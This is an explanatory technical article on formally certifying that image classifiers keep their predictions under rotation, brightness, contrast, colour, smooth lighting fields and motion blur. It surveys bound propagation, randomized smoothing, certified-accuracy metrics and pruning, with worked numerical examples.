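# Certified robustness to image transformations such as rotation, brightness and blur

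## What a certificate against image transformations states

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. A network that is accurate on average can still give a different answer when an image changes in a way that a person would hardly notice. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, mention pairs of images that differ only in brightness, or in a single pixel, and receive different labels. Small rotations can have the same effect. Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because the possible changes form a continuum and a test covers only finitely many of them. Certification proves that a given network's answer for a given image stays the same across a stated range of changes.

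The property to prove is local robustness. Let f(x) be the list of scores for an image x, and let S(x) be some set of images around x. The network is robust at x over S(x) if

argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

The property is called "local" because it applies to a single image, so a network may have it at one photograph of a stop sign and lack it at another. The definition requires the network's answer to be constant but not correct, so studies usually start from images that the network already classifies correctly. The rest of the property's meaning depends on the choice of S(x).

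### From norm balls to transformation sets

Most verification research has taken S(x) to be a norm ball, the set of all images within a stated distance ε of x, whatever the pattern of pixel changes. An image x′ is in the ball if ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p specifies how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any one pixel, so each pixel may vary independently within its own interval. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the summed squared changes. Even a tiny ball holds far too many images to check one by one. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, and Singh and colleagues point out that allowing two values for each of the 784 pixels already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

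A transformation set consists of all images that a transformation produces from x as its parameters range over a stated interval or box. A transformation parameter is a number that controls the change, such as an angle or a blur strength. For transformations that move pixels about, one formula describes the whole set. Write κ for the parameters, T for the map that moves coordinates, and I for interpolation, the rule that computes a pixel value at a position between grid points from the neighbouring pixels. A pixel of the transformed image then has the value

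p(κ) = I(T⁻¹(κ)).

The formula maps each pixel in the new image back to a position in the original, because mapping the original pixels forward would leave gaps and overlaps on the new grid. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for rotation. With coordinates measured from the image centre, the pixel at (i, j) in an image rotated by θ comes from the position (i cos θ + j sin θ, −i sin θ + j cos θ) in the original. That position rarely falls on a grid point, so the pixel's value has to be interpolated. Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with weights that fall off linearly along each axis.

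Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow one pixel through these steps. Their grid has odd integers as coordinates, and a rotation by −45 degrees moves the point at (2√2, 3√2), roughly (2.83, 4.24), to position (5, 1). The nearest of the point's four neighbours, at (3, 5), has a weight of about 0.57 in the average, and the new pixel's value is about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula also multiplies the result by a contrast factor α and adds a brightness offset β, so it covers changes in lighting as well as movement.

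Existing tools for norm balls don't work here, because a ball large enough to hold the rotated images is too large for a useful network to be robust over. Consider an image that is black to the left of a vertical line and white to the right. Shifting it one pixel to the right turns the column beside the line from white to black, a change of 1, which is the full range. The smallest ℓ∞ ball around the original that contains the shifted image therefore has radius 1. That ball contains every image, so no network that uses more than one label can be robust over it. Even a half-pixel shift is too much. Interpolation turns the column mid-grey, so the ball needs radius 0.5, and a ball of that radius around any black-and-white image contains the uniformly grey image. If a network gives two black-and-white images different labels, it can't be robust over both of their balls, because the grey image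 would need both labels. For comparison, a rotation by 10 degrees moves the middle of an MNIST image's border by about 2.4 pixels.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a sufficiently large ball may contain the transformed images, but it drops the constraints that define the transformation, and bounds over such a ball are too loose to prove anything. For brightness, a ball is usable but requires more robustness than necessary. A uniform offset of 0.03 lies inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03, so a certificate for the ball covers it, but the network must then also withstand every adversarial perturbation within that radius.

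A norm ball around an MNIST image extends in 784 directions, whereas the rotations of that image trace a one-dimensional curve through the same space. The curve bends because pixel values change nonlinearly with the angle. Durand and colleagues track one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign while the camera turns through 10 degrees, and its value goes from black to white and then to grey. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) cites this nonlinearity as the reason the problem is intrinsically much harder than verification over norm balls. Testing many angles cannot replace a proof, because an interval of angles yields uncountably many images and the network could fail between any two tested angles.

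Methods that seek a proof for every angle therefore wrap the curve in a simpler set. For each pixel they compute linear bounds, two linear functions of the parameters between which the pixel value always lies:

a₁κ + b₁ ≤ p(κ) ≤ a₂κ + b₂.

If both slopes are zero, the bounds reduce to an interval. The bounds must be sound, meaning no parameter value in the range can produce a pixel value outside them. A network that gives the same prediction for every image within the bounds therefore also gives it for every transformed image in the set they enclose. Input splitting tightens the bounds by dividing the parameter range into small pieces and certifying each one separately.

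### Bound propagation

Once the possible inputs have bounds, the proof uses bound propagation to compute bounds on each layer's values from the bounds on its inputs, up to the network's output. The proof succeeds if, for every other class, the correct class's score minus that class's score has a lower bound above zero.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method on a toy network with two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, each ranging over [−1, 1]. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to get a and b. The second layer computes a + b and a − b, then applies ReLU to get c and d. The class scores are c + d + 1 and d, and the task is to prove that the first always exceeds the second.

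The simplest kind of bound propagation computes one interval per neuron. The sum and the difference of the pixels each lie in [−2, 2], so a and b lie in [0, 2], c lies in [0, 4] and d lies in [0, 2]. The first score then lies in [1, 7] and the second in [0, 2]. The resulting lower bound on the first score minus the second is 1 − 2 = −1, so the proof fails. The claim is still true, because d appears in both scores and cancels, leaving c + 1, and c is never negative. Interval arithmetic loses this cancellation because it allows the two occurrences of d to take different values.

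Linear bounds keep track of such dependencies. Suppose the input z of a ReLU has limits l and u, with l below zero and u above. Then

λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ equal to 0 or 1.

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the function's graph. The lower bound is either zero or z itself, whichever leaves less area between the bounds. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear on its range and the bounds are exact. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper bounds are a ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and b ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding them cancels x₂ and gives a + b ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, compared with 4 from interval bounds.

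Applying the same backward substitution to the difference of the two scores removes d and gives the limits [1, 4]. The lower limit is positive, so the network gives every image in the square the same label. Computing a range for each score first and then subtracting gives [−1, 5.5], even with the improved bounds, and the proof fails again. The exact range is [1, 3], so the limits [1, 4] are still loose, and in a network with many layers this looseness can build up until nothing can be proved.

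DeepPoly, the system that Singh and colleagues built on this idea, keeps exactly one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron, since keeping both candidates for the lower bound could make the number of constraints grow exponentially. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents a closely related method, CROWN, which extends the substitution beyond ReLU to smooth functions such as the sigmoid and ends with two linear functions of the input that enclose each score. Over a norm ball, the extreme values of a linear function have a closed formula, so the last step takes little compute. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. With a transformation set, the substitution can go one step further back, from the pixels to the transformation's parameters, and so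 keep the constraint that all pixels turn by the same angle.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

When bound propagation fails to prove a property, the network's answer may really change somewhere in the set, or the bounds may have been too loose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes between incomplete and complete verifiers. An incomplete verifier either proves the property or returns no verdict. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or shows that it is false. Both kinds are sound, meaning that they never report a false property as proved. Complete verification can be slow because the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

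Current complete verifiers combine bound propagation with a search called branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative, and computes new bounds for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools of this type led the field in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry that stops after bound propagation, proved 544. It also ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks, so the search does not account for the whole gap.

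Software that implements a sound method can still be unsound. The competition organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, an established verifier that finished fourth, and one for the winner. Rounding is one source of error, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers use floating-point numbers. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to account for rounding and note that two earlier methods did not.

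Completeness also guarantees less for a transformation set than for a norm ball, because a complete verifier only decides whether the network misclassifies any image in the enclosure it receives. A misclassified image that it finds may lie in the gap between the linear bounds and the true curve, and so correspond to no rotation. Splitting the range of angles narrows that gap.

### A vote over random copies

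Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee without analysing the network's layers, by building a new classifier from the network. The new classifier makes many randomly altered copies of an image, runs the base network on each, and returns the most common label. If the alteration is Gaussian noise, a small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a label with a large majority keeps it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact radius of the ℓ2 ball around the image within which a given majority guarantees the same label. The radius grows with the strength of the noise and the winning label's lead.

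The argument does not depend on the network's architecture, so the method works with very large networks. In 2019 it became the first certified defence to scale to ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. It certified the correct label for 49% of the test images at radius 0.5 and for 12% at radius 3. These radii are small compared with the changes caused by moving edges. Shifting a ten-pixel edge by one pixel changes the image by a distance of √10, about 3.2, in a single colour channel. Balls of these sizes around an image with strong edges therefore contain only slight rotations.

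The resulting certificate is probabilistic, meaning that it rests on random sampling and has a small, stated probability of being wrong. The procedure can't compute the exact share of noisy copies that receive each label, so it estimates the share from a sample and allows for sampling error. A confidence of 99.9% for a range of rotations means that the probability of issuing an unjustified certificate because of an unlucky sample is at most one in a thousand. A justified certificate covers every angle in the range, not just 99.9% of them. The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so a robot that runs the base network once per frame to save time has no certificate.

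A deterministic certificate proves that the property holds for every member of the set, with no allowance for sampling error. Some applications require this. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who work towards verified runway detection for landing aircraft, rule out smoothing for this reason, and Durand and colleagues also class statistical guarantees as weaker. Deterministic methods must propagate bounds through the whole network, so the networks certified this way have mostly been much smaller than those with statistical guarantees.

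### Certified accuracy

Papers in this field usually report results as a single percentage, certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers the entire transformation set (or norm ball). It can never exceed ordinary accuracy and is often much lower. Ladner and colleagues give current figures for networks trained for certification on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, one convolutional network reaches 83.54% ordinary and 66.04% certified accuracy. For radius 8/255, a network of the same design, trained for that radius, reaches 57.19% and 35.49%. The larger ball includes uniform brightness changes only up to about 3% of the full range, so a norm-ball certificate covers even that modest change for only about a third of the images.

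Certified accuracy also depends on how long the verifier may run. In the same data, a wider network for radius 2/255 has higher ordinary accuracy than the first network, at 85.37%, but lower certified accuracy, at 60.28%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images for the wide network and 6.58% for the first. If all the undecided images proved robust, the wide network would have the higher certified accuracy, 74.61% against 72.62%. Certified accuracy is thus a lower limit on the share of images that the network classifies correctly and robustly, and which of two networks ranks higher can depend on the time limit.

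A more serious limitation is that certified accuracy covers only a chosen set of test images, and each certificate holds for just one of them. A camera in use captures images outside that set. For those, a certified accuracy of 66% is at best an estimate of how often a certificate would be available, and only if the new images resemble the test images. Small samples make the estimate less precise, and samples are often small because verification is slow. With 100 test images and a true share near one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points.

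The share of images that can be certified can also vary with the random seed used in training, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed. Their accuracies were nearly equal, with a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057 points. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.007. It certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points. On a second task, finding frost in images of the surface of Mars, the spread was smaller, at 4.9 to 6.3 points for most radii and 11.8 points for the largest.

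Le and Cao compare this spread with eleven papers that propose better certified training or certification. The largest improvement in any of them is 9.85 points, and none reports a confidence interval. The comparison is a little unfair to those papers, for two reasons. The ten MNIST networks had ordinary training, without any term that rewards certifiability, and networks trained for certification may well vary less. The certified share also falls most steeply around the radius used, 0.007, dropping from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so small differences between networks produce large differences in the count.

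Picking the best-scoring seed is not a dependable remedy either. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the MNIST networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.311. The experiment used norm balls and did not measure rotation or blur. It is relevant to comparisons between training methods, where a lead of a few points is weak evidence if only one network was trained with each method. Comparing two verifiers on the same network avoids the problem because the seed is the same for both.

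## Brightness, contrast and colour: a layer placed before the network

Brightening every pixel of an image by the same amount is a change described by a single number, so certifying a whole norm ball requires far more robustness than such a change does. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with Semantify-NN, which places a layer before the network that takes the transformation parameters as input and outputs the changed image. An ordinary norm-ball verifier then checks the enlarged network over a small box of parameter values instead of a ball of images.

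The construction works because a certificate concerns one image at a time. Let xᵢ be the pixels of that image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), let b be a brightness offset and let c be a change in contrast. Leaving aside the limits of the scale for now, the changed pixel is

x′ᵢ = (1 + c)xᵢ + b = xᵢ + c·xᵢ + b.

Since xᵢ is a constant, the expression is linear in c and b, and a standard network layer can compute it exactly. The weight from c to pixel i is xᵢ, the weight from b is 1, and the bias is xᵢ. The photograph becomes part of the network's weights, so every new photograph needs a new first layer, but the other layers stay the same. An MNIST network with 784 inputs becomes one with two inputs, c and b. The same construction also works for motion blur, because a blurred pixel is a weighted sum of fixed pixels.

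Papers name these changes differently, so a certificate's formula is a better guide to its scope than its label. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026), "brightness" means multiplying by a factor, and "contrast" means multiplying by a factor and adding an offset. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses one map, ψp + φ, for both.

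### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixels, 0.2 and 0.8, and a network whose only score is the first pixel minus the second, here −0.6. Suppose that scores below −0.5 mean one label and higher scores another. A brightness shift b between −0.1 and 0.1 has no effect on the score:

(0.2 + b) − (0.8 + b) = −0.6.

An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets the first pixel range over [0.1, 0.3] and the second over [0.7, 0.9], so the score can be anywhere from −0.8 to −0.4. The proof over the ball correctly fails, because the image with pixels 0.3 and 0.7 is in the ball and gets the other label. No brightness shift produces that image, since its first pixel is brighter than in the original and its second is darker. A contrast change c of up to 10% in either direction makes the score −0.6(1 + c), which stays between −0.66 and −0.54. Bounding the two pixels separately would give a wider range, from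 −0.70 to −0.50.

The layer helps only if the verifier tracks the parameter that the pixels share. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) proves that plain interval arithmetic gains nothing from the layer. For a brightness shift, it gives exactly the same output bounds as for the norm ball of the same radius. In the example, the layer's two outputs have the intervals [0.1, 0.3] and [0.7, 0.9], which don't record that both outputs depend on the same b. Linear bounds, such as those in CROWN or DeepPoly, keep b as a variable, so it cancels.

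Because the layer is exact, every misclassified image that a complete verifier now reports comes from specific values of b and c. Anyone can check the failure by applying those values to the photograph.

### Clipping, gamma and colour

Pixel values cannot go below black or above white, so a large brightness shift is no longer linear. Mohapatra and colleagues write the clipped pixel as a difference of two ReLUs. If z is the value before clipping, then

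min(max(z, 0), 1) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

A verifier for ReLU networks can already handle both terms. Suppose b ranges from −0.3 to 0.3 in the two-pixel example. At b = 0.3, the second pixel would reach 1.1 but is clipped to 1, so the score rises to −0.5. At b = −0.3, the first pixel is clipped to 0, and the score is again −0.5. The true range is therefore −0.6 to −0.5. The standard linear bounds on the ReLUs happen to give exactly this range, whereas separate pixel intervals give −1 to 0. In larger images, each pixel that may or may not clip adds an uncertain ReLU before the original network, and the bounds can get looser as these add up.

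Gamma correction raises each pixel to a power r. For a fixed pixel p strictly between 0 and 1, pʳ is a decreasing exponential curve in r. Semantify-NN does not include gamma, but its framework accepts any function that has linear bounds. Here, the straight line joining the curve's ends is an upper bound, and any tangent is a lower bound. For p = 0.2, pʳ falls from about 0.28 to 0.13 as r rises from 0.8 to 1.25, and the upper line is never more than about 0.013 above the curve.

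For colour, Mohapatra and colleagues use the hue, saturation and lightness of each pixel instead of its red, green and blue values. Hue is the position on a colour wheel, saturation is the strength of the colour, and lightness runs from black to white. Their unit of hue is 60 degrees, so a full turn runs from 0 to 6. As the hue h turns, the red channel follows a curve made of straight pieces. It is at full strength from 0 to 1, falls to nothing by 2, stays there until 4, and is back at full strength from 5 to 6. Four ReLUs reproduce it:

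red(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

The pixel's own lightness and saturation then scale and shift the result. Changing the saturation changes each channel linearly until the saturation reaches 0 or 1. Changing the lightness adds a bend at a lightness of one half, because colours are strongest there and fade towards black and white.

### Splitting the parameter range

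These bends limit how wide a range one pass of the verifier can certify. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a single pass with linear bounds certifies a set of images, it also certifies every weighted average of them. Without clipping, this adds no difficulty for brightness, since an average of brightened images is itself a brightened image. It does for hue, because the average of a red patch and the same patch in cyan is grey, so one pass over half the colour wheel would have to certify grey images that no hue shift creates. Input splitting removes most of these averages. The computation grows in proportion to the number of pieces, but for colour a few pieces were enough. For rotation, which needs far more, the system also has a form of splitting that takes less computation by merging the neuron ranges of many pieces and building one set of linear bounds for all of them.

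Mohapatra and colleagues tested fully connected and convolutional classifiers, small by present standards, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. The CIFAR-10 networks classified 60–70% of test images correctly and the GTSRB networks 94–95%. For each of 200 images, the team searched for the largest change it could certify against one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier than ruling out every wrong class. The table gives the averages for two fully connected networks, one for CIFAR-10 with six layers of 2,048 neurons and one for GTSRB with four layers of 256. The last column gives the average smallest change at which a grid search found a failure.

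| Network and change | One interval width for all pixels | A width for each pixel | Added layer | Added layer with splitting | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hue | 0.2° | 1.7° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| CIFAR-10, saturation | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| CIFAR-10, lightness | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Traffic signs, hue | 0.9° | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
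| Traffic signs, saturation | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Traffic signs, lightness | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

Without splitting, the added layer certifies a range 8 to 47 times as large as intervals whose width is set separately for each pixel. With splitting, five of the six average certified ranges come within about 10% of the change at which the network fails, so better bounds could add little. The exception is hue on CIFAR-10, where the average certified range is two thirds of that change. The traffic-sign network tolerates an average hue shift of 139 degrees, more than the distance from red to green, which suggests that it relies mostly on shape and on light and dark.

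Deeper networks need many more pieces, and the size of the pieces then affects how much of the range can be proved. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) presents VeeP, a tool that chooses the size of each piece based on the results of earlier ones. VeeP predicts the widest piece the verifier can prove and how much range it will certify per second. Computing time grows roughly exponentially with the width δ of a piece, so VeeP models this speed as αδ·exp(−βδ), which peaks at δ = 1/β. It then picks the width with the highest predicted speed among those it predicts the verifier can prove.

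VeeP was tested on brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, with networks as large as AlexNet, an early large classifier for ImageNet photographs. With a limit of 90 minutes, it certified on average at least 96% of the largest certifiable range, in 29 minutes. Splitting the range into equal pieces certified 73% in 62 minutes, and repeatedly halving it certified 74% in 54 minutes. These times are for one range around one image, so such proofs are suited to testing before deployment and are too slow for a moving robot to run on each frame.

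### Lighting that varies smoothly across an image

Light rarely falls evenly on a scene. A bias field is a smooth pattern of brightening and darkening across an image, and researchers first used it to model uneven intensity in magnetic resonance (MRI) scans. Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, brought it into verification. The factor that multiplies a pixel is now a polynomial in the pixel's position:

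x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ · Σ aₜₛ (i/n)ᵗ (j/m)ˢ, with t and s running from 0 to k,

for an image of n by m pixels. A third-order field has 16 coefficients. The image and the positions are constants, so the changed pixel is still linear in the coefficients, and an added layer with 16 inputs represents the field exactly. A field of order zero is a single factor for the whole image. A second polynomial, added to the result, would extend the model to offsets.

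In these studies the constant coefficient lies in [1 − ε, 1 + ε] and each of the other 15 in [−ε/15, ε/15]. In one corner of the image only the constant term matters, so the factor there varies by about ε. In the opposite corner all the terms add up, so the factor varies by up to 2ε. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a competition that included this task with ε = 0.06, so no pixel's brightness changed by more than 12%. The network was a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight convolutional layers and about 45,000 neurons, and verifiers had five minutes per image. Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues analysed much larger networks, with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, on data that included ImageNet and MRI scans.

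Training for such changes raises the certified share considerably if the training method also tracks the shared parameters. Henriksen and Lomuscio compared a leading method that uses interval arithmetic for the inner layers with their own, which uses linear bounds throughout. At the widest of five ranges, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had 82.9% accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. Interval-based training gave 46.3% accuracy and 35.2% certified accuracy, and training with linear bounds gave 76.6% and 62.9%. On MRI scans of brain tumours, linear bounds gave 97.4% accuracy and 96.6% certified accuracy, compared with 87.4% and 44.3% for intervals. At the narrowest range, the two methods were close on both datasets. Each pass through the data took eight to nine times as long with linear bounds as with ordinary training for the CIFAR-10 network, and nearly thirty times as long for the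 MRI network. The tables list the ranges as 1 to 40 without a unit, so it is hard to relate them to a physical change in lighting.

### Pruning neurons with unstable responses

Removing the parts of a network that loosen the bounds can also tighten a certificate. Pruning deletes neurons or weights, usually to make a network smaller and faster. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li et al., 2023) found that it can also raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, by up to 8.2% after ordinary training and 24.5% after adversarial training. What to prune seems to depend on the kind of image change. In *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), pruning methods designed for pixel noise often scored below 10% on robustness to semantic changes, which are recognisable alterations to an image, such as a change in brightness.

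*Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) prunes a network based on how its neurons respond to changes in brightness and contrast. The method makes copies of each training image with small random lighting changes and measures how far each neuron's value before the ReLU moves from its value on the original. The Unbiased and Smooth Neuron metric consists of the mean size of this movement, U, and the mean of its square, S. The training loss includes both, so training reduces the movement. For pruning, the method ranks channels (groups of neurons that share a filter) by S/U², corrected for layer width. Another loss term encourages a clear separation between channels to remove and channels to keep, and the method removes channels gradually during training.

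The ranking has a weak theoretical basis. If a neuron's value rises in proportion to the brightness shift, the mean movement is half the maximum and the mean square is a third of the maximum squared, so S/U² is 4/3 however strongly the neuron responds. A lemma in the paper also equates the mean absolute movement with the absolute value of the mean movement, which is wrong for a neuron that moves both up and down. The abstract and the body contradict each other on whether unstable neurons have low or high values of the metric, though the aim in both is to remove them. None of this affects the validity of the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

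The test task was to locate 24 keypoints on an aircraft in images of 64 by 64 pixels. A certificate here means that no predicted keypoint moves by more than one pixel under any change in the range, though the original prediction may still be wrong. The table gives the share of test images with a certificate for a seven-layer convolutional network.

| Pruning | Brightness ±2/255 | Brightness ±5/255 | Contrast ±1% | Contrast ±2% | Contrast ±5% |
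|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 95.5% |
| 10%, by the metric | 97.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| 20%, by the metric | 98.7% | 94.8% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| 20%, at random | 98.1% | 91.6% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 92.9% |
| 30%, by the metric | 98.1% | 93.5% | 96.8% | 96.1% | 94.2% |

The figures do not support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that their pruning consistently improves on the unpruned network. All the scores are multiples of 1/154, which suggests a test set of 154 images. If so, pruning 20% of the channels gained one or two images in three columns, changed nothing in a fourth and lost two images in the fifth. Pruning 10% was worse than no pruning in all five columns. Given the spread Le and Cao measured between training seeds, differences this small could easily be chance. The advantage over random pruning is more convincing, at up to six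 images for 20% and fourteen for 10%. Pruning has a clearer benefit for speed. On ResNet18, a deeper network, it cut verification time substantially but left fewer correct keypoints, though choosing channels by the metric preserved more of them than choosing at random.

### Which lighting changes the model covers

Multiplying every pixel by one factor and adding one offset describes a change in global exposure, such as a longer shutter time or a lamp that dims evenly over the whole scene. Image files usually store light on a curved scale, roughly the intensity to the power 1/2.2, but scaling the light still multiplies every stored value by a single factor. For example, doubling the light multiplies each value by about 1.37. The model is less faithful where the original photograph has clipped. A shorter exposure of an overexposed sky would bring back the clouds, whereas the formula turns the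 white area into an even grey. The formula also leaves out the extra graininess of pictures taken in low light.

A moving shadow darkens only one side of a sharp edge. A global factor cannot represent that, and a third-order bias field is too smooth to follow the edge. Glare adds light around a bright source and can erase the detail there, so neither model covers it. Haze reduces contrast more for distant objects than for near ones. Some lighting changes have no short formula, so other work learns the set of changed images from data.

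Coloured lamps multiply red, green and blue by different factors. A hue shift models this poorly because it turns every colour by the same angle and leaves grey unchanged, while an orange street lamp makes a grey road look orange. For a fixed image, the result would still be linear in three separate factors, one for each channel, and *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* already fits such factors when it generates attacks. An added layer with three inputs could therefore cover a single lamp that lights the whole scene evenly, but not a street lit by a lamp in one part and by daylight in another.

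## Motion blur: kernels whose strength varies

A camera that moves while its shutter is open smears each point of the scene over several pixels. The usual model for this is convolution, which replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is the kernel K, and the new value at position (i, j) of an image I is

(I ∗ K)[i, j] = Σ I[i + k, j + l] · K[k, l],

with the sum running over all entries of the kernel. The same weights apply at every position and, in a colour image, to each channel separately. If they sum to 1, the image keeps its overall brightness. A kernel with 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere is the identity, which changes nothing. Nine entries of 1/9 give a 3×3 box blur, which softens the image equally in all directions. A motion-blur kernel has its weights along a line.

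Each weight in a motion-blur kernel is the fraction of the exposure time that the camera spent at that displacement. *BAM! Bayesian Anything Model* (2026), a work on restoring degraded images, builds its kernels this way from simulated camera paths, by taking a histogram of the positions along each path and scaling it to sum to 1.

### From the identity to full blur

A single fixed kernel produces a single blurred image, and running the network on that image settles the matter. A proof becomes necessary when the strength of the blur can take any value in a range. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, control the strength with one number z between 0 and 1. The kernel is

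K(z) = A·z + B,

and A and B follow from two conditions: K(0) must be the identity, and K(1) must be the kernel for full blur.

For motion at 45 degrees, the full 3×3 kernel has the rows (0, 0, 1/3), (0, 1/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 0). Its centre entry has to fall from 1 to 1/3 as z goes from 0 to 1, which gives 1 − (2/3)z. The two corner entries on the diagonal rise from 0 to 1/3, so each is z/3, and the other six stay at 0. Collecting the terms that contain z gives

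A = (0, 0, 1/3), (0, −2/3, 0), (1/3, 0, 0), row by row,

and B is the identity. The entries of A sum to zero, so the weights of K(z) sum to 1 at every strength.

Because convolution is linear, the blurred image is (I ∗ A)z + I ∗ B. For example, a pixel with value 0.9 whose top-right and bottom-left neighbours are 0.3 and 0.6 has the value 0.9 − 0.3z under blur, which falls to 0.6 at full strength. The two convolutions, I ∗ A and I ∗ B, give the weights and biases of an added layer like the one used for brightness, and a standard verifier can then check the enlarged network over z. The method's theorem also allows several parameters z₁ to zₘ, with one more convolution for each additional parameter, but every kernel in the experiments has only one.

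Convolving with B returns the original image, and convolving with A returns the fully blurred image minus the original. The formula therefore simplifies to (1 − z) times the original plus z times the fully blurred image. As z varies, the image moves along a straight line between the two. The layer represents this line exactly, whereas linear bounds can only enclose the curve that rotation traces. Blur also needs no clipping, because an average of pixel values stays within the valid range.

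Brückner and Lomuscio treat sharpening in the same way, but it can push pixel values out of range. At full strength, its 3×3 kernel has 2 at the centre and −1/4 at the four adjacent entries, so a white pixel surrounded by black ones gets the value 2, although the maximum is 1. The added layer does not clip these values, so the certificate covers the unclipped image, not the one an image file would store.

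### The minimum and maximum of each neighbourhood

An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022) aims to cover every kernel of a given size at once. For a k×k kernel, it lets each pixel take any value between the smallest and the largest in the k×k box around it. No weighted average of the box can fall outside this range. A norm-ball verifier then checks the network with a separate interval for each pixel. A successful proof would hold for all k×k kernels with non-negative weights that sum to 1, even if the kernel changed from one pixel to the next.

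Each interval on its own is as tight as possible, because a kernel with all its weight on the darkest neighbour attains the lower limit and one with all its weight on the brightest attains the upper. But an ordinary blur applies the same kernel to the whole image, and the intervals do not include that constraint.

In an image of a white vertical line, one pixel wide, on a black background, each row has the pixel values 0, 1, 0 around the line. Horizontal blur with a three-entry kernel of strength z changes these to z/3, 1 − 2z/3 and z/3. A neuron that adds the three values receives exactly 1 at every strength, and a verifier that keeps z as a variable computes this sum exactly. The neighbourhood method gives each of the three pixels the interval [0, 1], so the sum can be anything from 0 to 3. These intervals include images in which the line has vanished or is three pixels wide.

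The same thing happens with handwritten digits. If a digit's strokes are at most two pixels wide, every stroke pixel has a background pixel in its 3×3 neighbourhood, so the box around the digit contains a blank image. No network can be robust over the boxes of two such digits with different labels, because both boxes contain the blank image, just as large norm balls both contain the grey image.

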